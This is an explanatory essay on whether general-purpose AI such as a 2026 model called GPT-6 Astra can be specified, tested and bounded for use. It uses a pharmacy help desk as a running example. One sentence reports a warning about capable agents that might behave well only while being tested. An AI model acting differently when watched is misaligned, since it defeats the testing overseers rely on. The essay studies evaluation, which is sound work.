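# Can general AI capability be specified, measured and bounded for deployment?

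## What "general" means, and what it takes to clear a system for use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year. In the first, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's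 behalf, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Neither man described a result that would have proved him wrong. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on September 10, found no definition, test or threshold of evidence in either statement, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. For some tests, the society had only results from earlier GPT models, because nobody had run the test on Astra. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". This lack of agreement predates the current models, since a survey at a 2020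 conference already had at least seven rival proposals to compare.

Brockman more or less agreed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that no such moment had come. He said that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "blurry". He also described it to reporters as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

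A hospital or a bank can leave that question open, but it needs to find out whether a model like Astra is good enough for a particular job and to keep it to that job. Engineers have a procedure for this that works well for machines with one purpose. It is harder to say how much of the procedure applies to a machine that will attempt almost anything, and much of the difficulty comes from the word "general".

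### Breadth and level

Developers build and test a narrow AI system for one task or a short list of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A general-purpose model can competently attempt a wide range of distinct tasks, including many that nobody specifically trained it for. Lawmakers have written their own definitions. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds a comparison with people, so anyone who uses it has to say which people and which tasks.

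The researchers who adopted the term AGI wanted to revive the ambition of building thinking machines, which most of their colleagues had dropped. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007 as a contrast to narrow AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), traces the community behind it to the 1990s, a lean time for the field, when talking about building such machines made a researcher look like a crank.

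Musser also distinguishes breadth, the variety of tasks a system can attempt, from level, how well it does them. Current usage tends to merge the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting programs that led to today's chatbots, were barely articulate, but people could give them almost any request. Todd classifies Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, as perhaps broad and weak. *Levels of AGI*, from Google DeepMind, uses the same two dimensions. Both scales are continuous, as Todd points out, so any threshold for "AGI" is a choice.

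Neither the number of different inputs a system accepts nor its training task determines its breadth. A calculator can add more pairs of numbers than anyone could type in a lifetime, but it still does only one sort of thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, observes that developers train a language model on a single task too, predicting the next word. But predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so the models turned out to be usable for things their developers had never trained them to do.

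People who define AGI differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, judging it by breadth. Todd, writing before Astra's release, said it was not, because he required the level of skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it by learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation, known for its series of AI puzzles, tested Astra and declined to claim that it qualified.

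Some specialists doubt that better wording would settle much. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and memory. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thought that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

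Breadth makes a system harder to approve than a high level of skill does. Deep Blue played better chess than any of its makers, but deciding whether it was fit for a chess match required no new theory of testing. Although GPT-2 was weak, its makers could not have listed everything people would ask it to do.

### Specify, measure, bound

Clearing a system for use means deciding that people may rely on it for some purpose. Engineers usually do this in three steps. They specify what the system is meant to do, measure how well it does that, and bound the system by limiting its use to conditions where those measurements hold. They need the specification to have something definite to measure. If they don't bound the system, the measurements may not apply to the conditions users are in.

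Suppose a pharmacy wants two pieces of software. The simpler one is a drug-interaction checker. A pharmacist picks medicines from a fixed dictionary, and the program grades each pair from harmless to dangerous. A dictionary of 2,000 medicines has 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. The specification fits in one sentence: for each pair, show the grade given in a reference table that the pharmacy's clinical advisers have approved. To measure the program, a tester can run every pair and count the grades that differ from the table.

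Real interactions also depend on dose, age and kidney function. Including these makes checking every case impractical, because an expert has to settle the right answer to each one. But the tester still has a list of the possible cases and can draw from it at random. Suppose the program catches all of 3,000 dangerous cases drawn this way. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of it catching *n* cases in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So the tester can state, with 95% confidence, that the program misses fewer than about one in a thousand of the dangerous cases on the list. This holds only for that list and for the proportions in which the tester drew from it. A set of tasks, together with the weight each one gets in the average, is called a task distribution.

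Bounding the checker takes almost no work. The form accepts only medicines in the dictionary, so nobody can enter a herbal tea or a cattle drug. Only pharmacists have a login. When a manufacturer launches a 2,001st medicine, pharmacists can't enter it until someone has added it to the dictionary and tested the checker on it.

The pharmacy also bought a help desk, a general-purpose model behind a chat window on the shop's website. The model is instructed to answer questions about medicines and orders, and it has access to stock levels and opening hours. Customers can type anything. One asks in ordinary words whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, the sort of case the interaction checker handles. Another asks the same thing but misspells the drug and mentions the blood thinner only six messages later. People send photographs of loose pills, ask about the dog's tablets, or want a letter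 to their insurer. Occasionally somebody asks how many sleeping pills would be too many and gives no reason.

A tester can list a fair amount here, including last year's customer questions, the opening hours and the known dangerous pairs of drugs, each of which can be phrased in a few dozen ways. But the tester cannot list all future questions, because their wordings and combinations are endless, and a help desk that turns out to be good at letters to insurers will get more requests for them. Nor can the tester write out all the right answers in advance, since many depend on who is asking and why. The possible mistakes are also hard to list. The checker can go wrong by showing the wrong grade or none at all, whereas the help desk might grade the interaction correctly and then suggest a dose nobody asked for.

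This undermines the calculation based on 3,000 clean draws. A tester could still draw at random from last year's chat logs, and the result would hold for customers who resemble last year's. But if the shop starts selling weight-loss injections, or schoolchildren start using the chat window to do their homework, the sample came from the wrong population. Testers need experiments to find out how far good results on old questions predict good results on unfamiliar ones, because counting clean draws doesn't measure that.

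The limits on the help desk also differ in kind from those on the checker. The pharmacy can instruct the model to discuss only pharmacy matters and add a second program to screen the messages, but the underlying model can still write essays and computer code. The checker has no other abilities to restrict, whereas much of the work of bounding the help desk is listing what it must not do.

OpenAI's release of Astra has the same features on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* states the model's purpose as "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you", and the company's *GPT-6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work* describes a model "built for all the work businesses need to get done". It would be unfair to read these advertisements as engineering documents, but no tester could turn either statement into a list of test cases.

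OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists about forty measurements instead of one. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflow tasks across professions. The post also includes a score for transcribing string quartets. On HealthBench Professional, a health test, Astra scored 63.4%, but a pharmacy manager cannot convert that figure into the share of customers the help desk would mislead.

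OpenAI bounded Astra largely by withholding capabilities. Fried reported that at launch the public version refused to write working demonstrations of software attacks, and that the company kept the most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. No outside authority had to approve any of this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, the American government's review before release was voluntary, the government disclaimed any power to clear the model, and Europe has no check before release.

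### A model and the systems built on it

The pharmacy would be clearing the whole system built around Astra, not just the model. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is what people actually use, which includes the model, its instructions, tools, memory and filters, the chat window, and perhaps a pharmacist who takes over when a conversation goes badly. The software around the model is called the harness, and it can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize got 62.7% from Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI cautions that its own scores came from its research environment or its developer interface, and that the ChatGPT customers use may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ.

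Changing the model while keeping the same harness can also cause problems. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI staff had spent much of the year painstakingly writing instructions to show their models how to do things properly, and that a number of these instructions now made Astra perform worse. So if the pharmacy's supplier replaces the model behind the chat window, the pharmacy has a new system under the old name, and its earlier test results are for the previous system.

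This distinction is often missing from claims about AGI. Around the time of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society pointed out that Astra cannot necessarily do by itself what several AI systems have done together.

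There are three main views on how to clear such systems for use. The first is to keep the engineers' procedure and to build and test AI for listed tasks, even when it is built on a general-purpose model. The second is to measure generality itself as an ability profile, with a separate score for each ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) obtains these scores by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. The third is that generality is open-ended and no list of tasks or abilities will cover it. Agüera y Arcas says the things one can ask of a language model are open-ended.

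## The case for building and testing systems for listed tasks

If the engineers' procedure fails because general-purpose systems are too broad, developers can build narrower ones. Some critics of general-purpose AI want developers to build every system like the drug-interaction checker, with a stated job and a test for that job. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the best-known argument for this in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru repeated the view in an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). She said that chasing ever bigger models goes against the engineering principle of building specific tools for specific contexts, and that it produces poor tools because nobody has defined the tasks properly.

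### The testing argument

Engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods. An undefined system like AGI, Gebru and Torres write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the rest of the article, including its advice to developers. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is as follows:

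1. To test whether a system is safe, a tester has to know what it is for and under what conditions it will operate.
2. A system that its makers offer for any task in any environment has no stated function and no stated operating conditions.
3. So nobody can design appropriate tests of what people should and should not use it for.
4. A system that nobody can test appropriately is not safe to put into use.
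5. So developers should build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

Gebru and Torres compress the last few steps into a phrase when they call current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe".

A lift shows why operating conditions matter. The manufacturer states a maximum load, and the inspector tests the lift at that load plus a margin. Without the stated load, the inspector would not know how much weight to use, and a successful trip with four people would be little evidence that the lift could carry twelve. For a self-driving car, engineers call the stated conditions its operational design domain. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point with the kind of description that Gebru and Torres had in mind, "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". An inspector could not design a test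 from that description because it sets no limits on the environment.

Gebru and Torres's objection doesn't depend on how capable the system is. It applies even to a simple, harmless and obedient program if nobody has said what it is for. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio gave a different warning in *Science*, where they asked governments to prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". They were concerned with very capable agents, which might do damage during a test or behave well only while being tested.

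Most of their article traces the ambition to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics, through a group of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they label TESCREAL. That history is disputed, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. But none of the five steps in the testing argument mentions where the ambition came from, so a reader can accept either the history or the argument without the other.

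### What testers lose without a task

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains how a listed task helps testers. Developers of a task-specific system collect example inputs with known right answers, train the system on most of them and hold back the rest. Evaluators then run the system on the held-back examples and count its errors. The task determines what counts as an error and limits the possible inputs, so evaluators can judge whether the test covers them. Someone else with the same examples and the same measure can repeat the process and should get the same result. Over the past decade, lawmakers came to rely on these properties when they wrote rules requiring audits and impact assessments.

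Wang and colleagues argue that none of this holds for a general-purpose model. Its developers trained it to predict the next word, which is not what customers buy it for. Evaluators therefore choose an ability such as reasoning, write questions that seem to require it, and hope that the score carries over to real work. Wang and colleagues call that connection "quite tenuous". The tests are also harder to repeat, because small differences in prompting or further training can make one model behave differently on what looks like the same task. They also think that testing a model by itself leaves out most of what causes harm. California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer cannot determine this from the model alone, because it depends on who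 uses the model and what procedures surround it.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, which Raji, Bender and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT existed, argues against the idea that a developer could build a test broad enough to stand for everything. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that promises to show everything in the whole wide world. The rooms hold odd assortments, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers treat as measures of general ability. Each benchmark consists of particular data that particular people collected and scored in a particular way, and nothing in it justifies a claim about tasks in general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add, citing other researchers, that benchmarks presented as "holistic"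 tend to be bundles of unrelated specific ones. The forty or so measurements that OpenAI published for Astra are open to the same objection, because even though each may be a good test, together they are not a sample of everything customers will ask.

A third line of support comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. In early 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which focused on technical ways to make general-purpose AI safer. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology replied within days in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), arguing that the experts had confused safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended. Safety depends on how machines, people and rules work together, so nobody can determine it by examining one component.

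Dobbe borrows the phrase "curse of flexibility" from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The strength of steel limits how many storeys a bridge designer can add. Programmers have no such physical limit, so they add functions until the only constraint is what people can still understand, and when something goes wrong they usually add a patch. Leveson thought the worst problems arise when no one can say what a program is supposed to do or avoid. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. He argues that selling one model as the base for thousands of products also separates the programmers from the people who know the ward or railway where each product will be used. Wang and colleagues describe the same gap as a problem for liability, which usually covers only foreseeable harm. The maker of a hiring tool can foresee how it might do harm, but the maker of a general-purpose model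 cannot foresee most of its uses.

Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron in the heading of his conclusion, but the text is milder. He asks whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, answers "In some ways, yes", and suggests that engineers would do better with simpler models in many safety-critical settings.

His argument supports only the milder version. If no model is safe in isolation, then none is unsafe in isolation either, whether narrow or general. In one of his own examples, a face-recognition system is narrow, accurate and reliable, yet a government that persecutes a minority can do great harm with it. In another, weather forecasts are often wrong, but airlines use them safely because pilots get live measurements and train for surprises. By this reasoning, engineers could also build a safe arrangement around an unreliable general-purpose model. They would find it much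 harder, as Dobbe points out, because they can't describe the behaviour of the component they are designing around, but the task isn't a contradiction in terms.

### Testing for everything and testing enough for one use

Gebru and Torres's first step, that a tester must know what a system is for, has some exceptions. A steel mill can publish the strength and melting point of its beams without knowing whether they will end up in a hospital or a car park, and the building's engineer checks that they are suitable. A model developer could likewise publish a data sheet of abilities and leave the rest to the customer. Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this parallel when they discuss liability for component parts. The law can treat a component separately from the finished product because the component stays recognisable inside it. But a customer who fine-tunes a model, training it further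 on their own examples, changes the component itself. Unlike steel, a model can also be made to behave differently by a page of instructions.

The second step is true of Astra as OpenAI advertised it, but less clearly true of the pharmacy's help desk, which has a purpose that can be stated in one sentence, a known group of customers and a year of chat logs. Gebru and Torres are describing a product for everyone, while most organisations that deploy AI are deciding on something with a narrower use.

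Much of the dispute depends on this difference. The fact that nobody can test a model for everything does not imply that nobody can test a system enough for a particular use. No test covers everything, and even the interaction checker had to be tested on a sample of cases once it took dose and kidney function into account. Wang and colleagues come close to making this point when they recommend that regulators focus on applications and their consequences. They also say that harms show up in the combination of a model and its context, which an evaluator can presumably study.

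The amount of testing the pharmacy needs depends on how much harm it can accept. Suppose experts check 3,000 randomly chosen help-desk conversations about medicines and find no dangerous advice. By the same calculation as for the checker, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand such conversations contain dangerous advice, as long as future customers resemble past ones. That error rate would be excellent for questions about opening hours, but if the help desk handles 10,000 conversations about medicines a month, it could still mean up to about ten dangerous answers a month.

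To get the figure below one in 100,000, the pharmacy would need about 300,000 conversations without an error. For the original checker, a computer could compare that many grades with the reference table overnight, but for the help desk, someone qualified has to read each answer. At three minutes each, that takes 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one pharmacist. A second AI model could read the answers instead, but someone would have to test that model too. Testing for a single use may therefore be possible in principle but too expensive in settings where mistakes kill people, which are the ones Dobbe's advice concerns.

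His other lesson, that a safe system can contain unreliable parts, suggests a way to reduce the testing needed. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist approve every answer about medicines. Suppose 3,000 test conversations show that the model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and the pharmacist misses one error in 100. Dangerous errors would then reach customers in fewer than 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, conversations. This assumes that the pharmacist catches the model's mistakes as well as any others, which could easily be false. A fluent wrong answer is hard to spot, and people who check a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop looking closely. The pharmacy can test the assumption by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the pharmacist misses.

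Defenders of listed tasks have a better reply than cost: random sampling doesn't test for deliberate misuse. A random sample of ordinary conversations shows how often the help desk fails in ordinary use, but not how often it fails when someone is trying to talk it into something dangerous. The checker's form gives such a person no way to try this, but the help desk accepts any message. Its tester therefore also has to show that it resists requests for things it shouldn't do, and the list of those is open-ended. So the inference from "untestable for everything" to "untestable for this use" is stronger where hostile strangers can type whatever they like than where, say, a clerk uses the same model to sort invoices.

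Listing the task does not guarantee a good test either. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal checks, but when researchers at the University of Michigan tried it on their own hospital's patients, it missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its function was clearly stated, but the test conditions had not matched those on the wards. A defender of narrow systems can fairly reply that outsiders were able to count the misses, because the tool made one kind of prediction and patient records showed who had developed sepsis. Nobody could count failures this way for a system whose stated task is "anything you can do on a computer".

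### The comparison with licensed professionals

People routinely clear other people for open-ended work. An American pharmacist qualifies by completing a degree that includes well over a thousand hours of supervised practice, then passing an exam of around two hundred questions. The exam cannot cover most of what customers will ask over the next forty years. One could argue that if a sample of questions is good enough for the pharmacist, it should be good enough for a model that gets a higher mark.

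Exams can leave many basic abilities untested mainly because human candidates share a common make-up. An examiner who sees a candidate work out a child's dose can assume much else, such as that the candidate can read a label and will remember what the customer said a minute ago. No exam tests these abilities, because anyone who can do the hard part has them too. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) supply a reason in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, though they are arguing about something else. They describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution tuned to survival. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find chess easy and walking hard, while for people it is the reverse. An exam that tests only what people find difficult may therefore miss the tasks a machine gets wrong.

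An exam is also only one of the ways a profession controls its members. Pharmacists have worked under supervision, can lose their licence, and may not perform surgery, whatever their exam score. A pharmacist with a dangerous misconception also endangers only the customers of one shop, but if a chain installs a model with that misconception in all its branches, it endangers the customers of every branch at once.

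These answers refute the simple claim that a high exam mark should clear a model, but they don't show that samples of tasks are useless for clearing models. The calculation from 3,000 clean conversations did not depend on what kind of mind was answering. If the conversations are drawn at random from the real work, they are as informative about a model as about a person. A shared make-up matters when examiners have to infer performance at work from a different kind of test, such as using a written exam to predict how a pharmacist will serve customers. A model therefore needs a larger test than a pharmacist does, and one much closer to the actual job. Researchers can measure whether abilities also cluster in AI models, so that success on one task is good evidence about another.

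The rest of the licensing system could also apply to models. A hospital could start a model under supervision with a few permitted duties, add others as its record grows and withdraw permission after a serious error. Supporters of listed tasks have little reason to object, since a licence to practise pharmacy is a long, loosely worded list of permitted tasks.

### Generality as a goal

A separate argument is about what researchers should try to build. Whether someone thinks AGI is a good or bad goal for research, they could still judge Astra either fit or unfit for use in a pharmacy.

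Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Of the six traps they name, the most relevant to testing is "generality debt", modelled on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. A developer who promises a general tool can put off deciding what the tool should do and for whom, but somebody has to decide eventually, and by then it takes more work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count eight meanings of "generality" in AI research, including the number of tasks a system can perform, the variety of inputs it accepts and its performance on data it never saw in training. Most papers that rely on the word leave its meaning unspecified. The pharmacy takes on generality debt when it buys a model "for all the work businesses need to get done" and has to write the specification itself.

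Another trap they describe is the "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt goals because of luck or money. They point out that the field neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's models, for decades for reasons that proved mistaken, and they think a field with one dominant goal risks repeating that mistake. They recommend a larger number of specific goals, chosen with help from users and other disciplines.

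They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They admit that some attempts, such as *Levels of AGI*, avoid part of the trouble, and that they cannot rule out further improvement. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. These are judgments about how researchers and companies behave, and the paper doesn't test them. Vague aims can also be productive. Today's general-purpose models came out of work on text prediction that began without a list of uses. This history is evidence against the idea that good engineering has to begin with a specific goal, but it doesn't help a buyer find out whether the resulting system works.

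Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the idea of generality itself. They say that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

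They are probably right about the sliver, but it contains almost everything customers would pay for. They also question whether one model can cover it well, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem, and cases in which training a system on several tasks at once makes it worse at some of them. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owes its success to being designed for that one purpose. They argue that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be given to separate AI systems.

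They allow an exception for a general system that develops specialised parts internally and sends each request to the right one, and they note that some large models already work this way. This exception greatly weakens the slogan, since the buyer of such a model still gets one product that accepts any request. Astra's launch results, which range from mathematics to string quartets, don't suggest that breadth has severely harmed its skill. They also don't show whether a model built only for mathematics, with the same resources, would do better at it.

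Goldfeder and colleagues offer only partial support for testing against a list. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, as well as at useful tasks they can't, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. They reject checklists of skills as a "Sisyphean endeavor" because there are infinitely many possible skills. Test results also go out of date if the system keeps learning. Their proposal is compatible with the engineers' procedure only if the system learns a task and then stops changing, so that a tester can examine the resulting specialist.

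### General capability from bounded services

Combining specialists would be a convenient way to get general capability if specialists are easier to test. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His basic unit is a service, which takes a particular kind of task, such as translation or circuit design, and delivers a limited result with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow to handle tasks that no existing service can do. Together, the services could do anything a single general agent could, although no individual service has general ability or pursues its own goal across the whole collection.

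Drexler allowed each service to know about things outside its job. A good translation program has to know something about every subject people write about, but its task is still to translate. This distinction between what a system knows and what its makers ask of it answers part of Gebru and Torres's objection. The remaining difficulty, as with the pharmacy, is that a service built on a general-purpose model may do other things if someone asks.

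Goldfeder and colleagues want something similar for medicine and science, with the strongest available specialists joined into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". In her interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru proposed a version with different politics. Small, local organisations, such as those working on languages with little digital text, would build modest models from data they select themselves, then pool their tools to challenge the big companies.

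Combining services brings back some of the testing problem. A hundred services can form 4,950 pairs, and 970,200 different sequences of three if no service appears twice. Even if every service passes its own test, one may send another an input that the second service's testers never considered. Dobbe stresses that accidents happen in systems whose components all work perfectly. Engineers can limit this risk by restricting which services may call which others and testing those connections, as they do in aircraft, but each restriction reduces what the collection can do. And if the public is to use the collection as a general assistant, a coordinator has to read each request and decide which services to call. Its task can be described in one sentence, but its inputs are as open-ended as those of the help desk, because customers could ask about anything.

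## The case for measuring generality as a profile of abilities

A general-purpose model might need only a short list of abilities to handle the endless range of things people may ask of it. When a customer misspells ibuprofen and mentioned a blood thinner six messages earlier, a help-desk model has to read, remember, know some pharmacology and reason from it to answer well. It needs much the same abilities to write a letter to an insurer. So a developer could publish a profile of the model's abilities instead of a list of tasks. Supporters think this would let testers specify what "general" means.

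### Levels of performance and breadth

Google DeepMind researchers took an early step in this direction in 2023 with a grid that classified AI systems by performance and breadth. The published version, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), ranks performance from 0 (no AI) to 5. An "Emerging" system, at level 1, performs about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

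The grid had two columns for breadth, narrow and general, and a system had to be able to learn new skills to count as general. Deep Blue was in the narrow column, at the Exceptional level. The chatbots of September 2023 were in the general column but only at the Emerging level, because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

Morris and colleagues rated a system by the level it reached on "most" tasks, but left open which tasks those were and how many counted as most. They thought it impossible to list everything a general system could do, so they wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tests. Once a system passed the great majority of these tests, including the new ones, they would assume that its remaining failures were too specialised to matter in practice. That assumption seems fair for awarding a label, but it is harder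 to justify in a pharmacy, where an unusual failure could poison somebody.

The two columns also put very different systems together. By this scheme a fully self-driving car is narrow, and so is a program that plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, insisted that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five steps above zero:

- G.1: one speciality, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives of it
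- G.2: a closely related set of tasks
- G.3: several domains that call on different mental abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

The Go program AlphaGo is rated G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 is rated G.3, and so is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and considerably more capable model from Anthropic that could operate a web browser. The scale therefore doesn't distinguish between the two chatbots. To decide whether a newer model has reached G.4, someone would have to list and count the domains, which raises the same problem as listing and counting individual tasks.

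### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have spent more than a century making lists of human abilities. They give many people many different tests and infer a common ability when scores rise and fall together, as when people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others. The most widely used result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a face to a name. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, and the top layer is general intelligence. Nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this design.

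In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors adapted the theory to machines in *A Definition of AGI*. One of them was Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who had combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. By their definition, an AGI has at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult, by which they mean one such person and not the pooled expertise of all of them. They then name ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and add up the points. A total of 100% would be AGI. These are their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

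| Ability | One thing a tester might ask | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Would a shopper know that the crisps in a can are mouldy? | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
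| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of seven. The adaptation test is a card game that neurologists use on patients, in which the player is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to work out the sorting rule.

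Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a system must be able to do and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. The evaluator picks the best tests available at the time and judges the answers. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two evaluators can arrive at different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that if the list of abilities comes from psychology, a developer can't quietly drop the ones in which its product does badly, because psychologists settled the categories beforehand. OpenAI chose the forty or so measurements in its launch post for Astra itself, so it could have left out weak areas. But the paper also notes that the psychological definition requires only that a system cover ten areas, not that it cope with new conditions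 within any of them.

The most striking result in the table is that both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests check whether a model remembers yesterday's conversation, last weekend's film or the layout the team agreed on this week. Neither model kept anything from one conversation to the next, so users had to explain themselves again each time. Developers get round this by pasting long records into the model's input, and they compensate for unreliable recall of facts by giving the model a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", consider them expensive and fragile, and expect them to fail on jobs that build up weeks of context.

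A buyer might not care whether the model remembers a fact itself or looks it up in a file. If the help desk looks up a customer's penicillin allergy and acts on it, the customer is no worse off than if the model had learned about the allergy. The difference matters to the buyer only when the lookup fails, for instance when the file has grown so long that the model overlooks the allergy. Since a pharmacy approves a whole system, it can use a zero score for the model's own memory to decide what to test in the system, but the score doesn't determine whether the system passes.

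Nobody seems to have published a full set of these scores for a model released in 2026, perhaps partly because grading by hand is slow. In August the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, took its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 table. Without newer scores, we can't tell how far Astra has moved beyond 57% under this definition, or whether the memory score is still zero.

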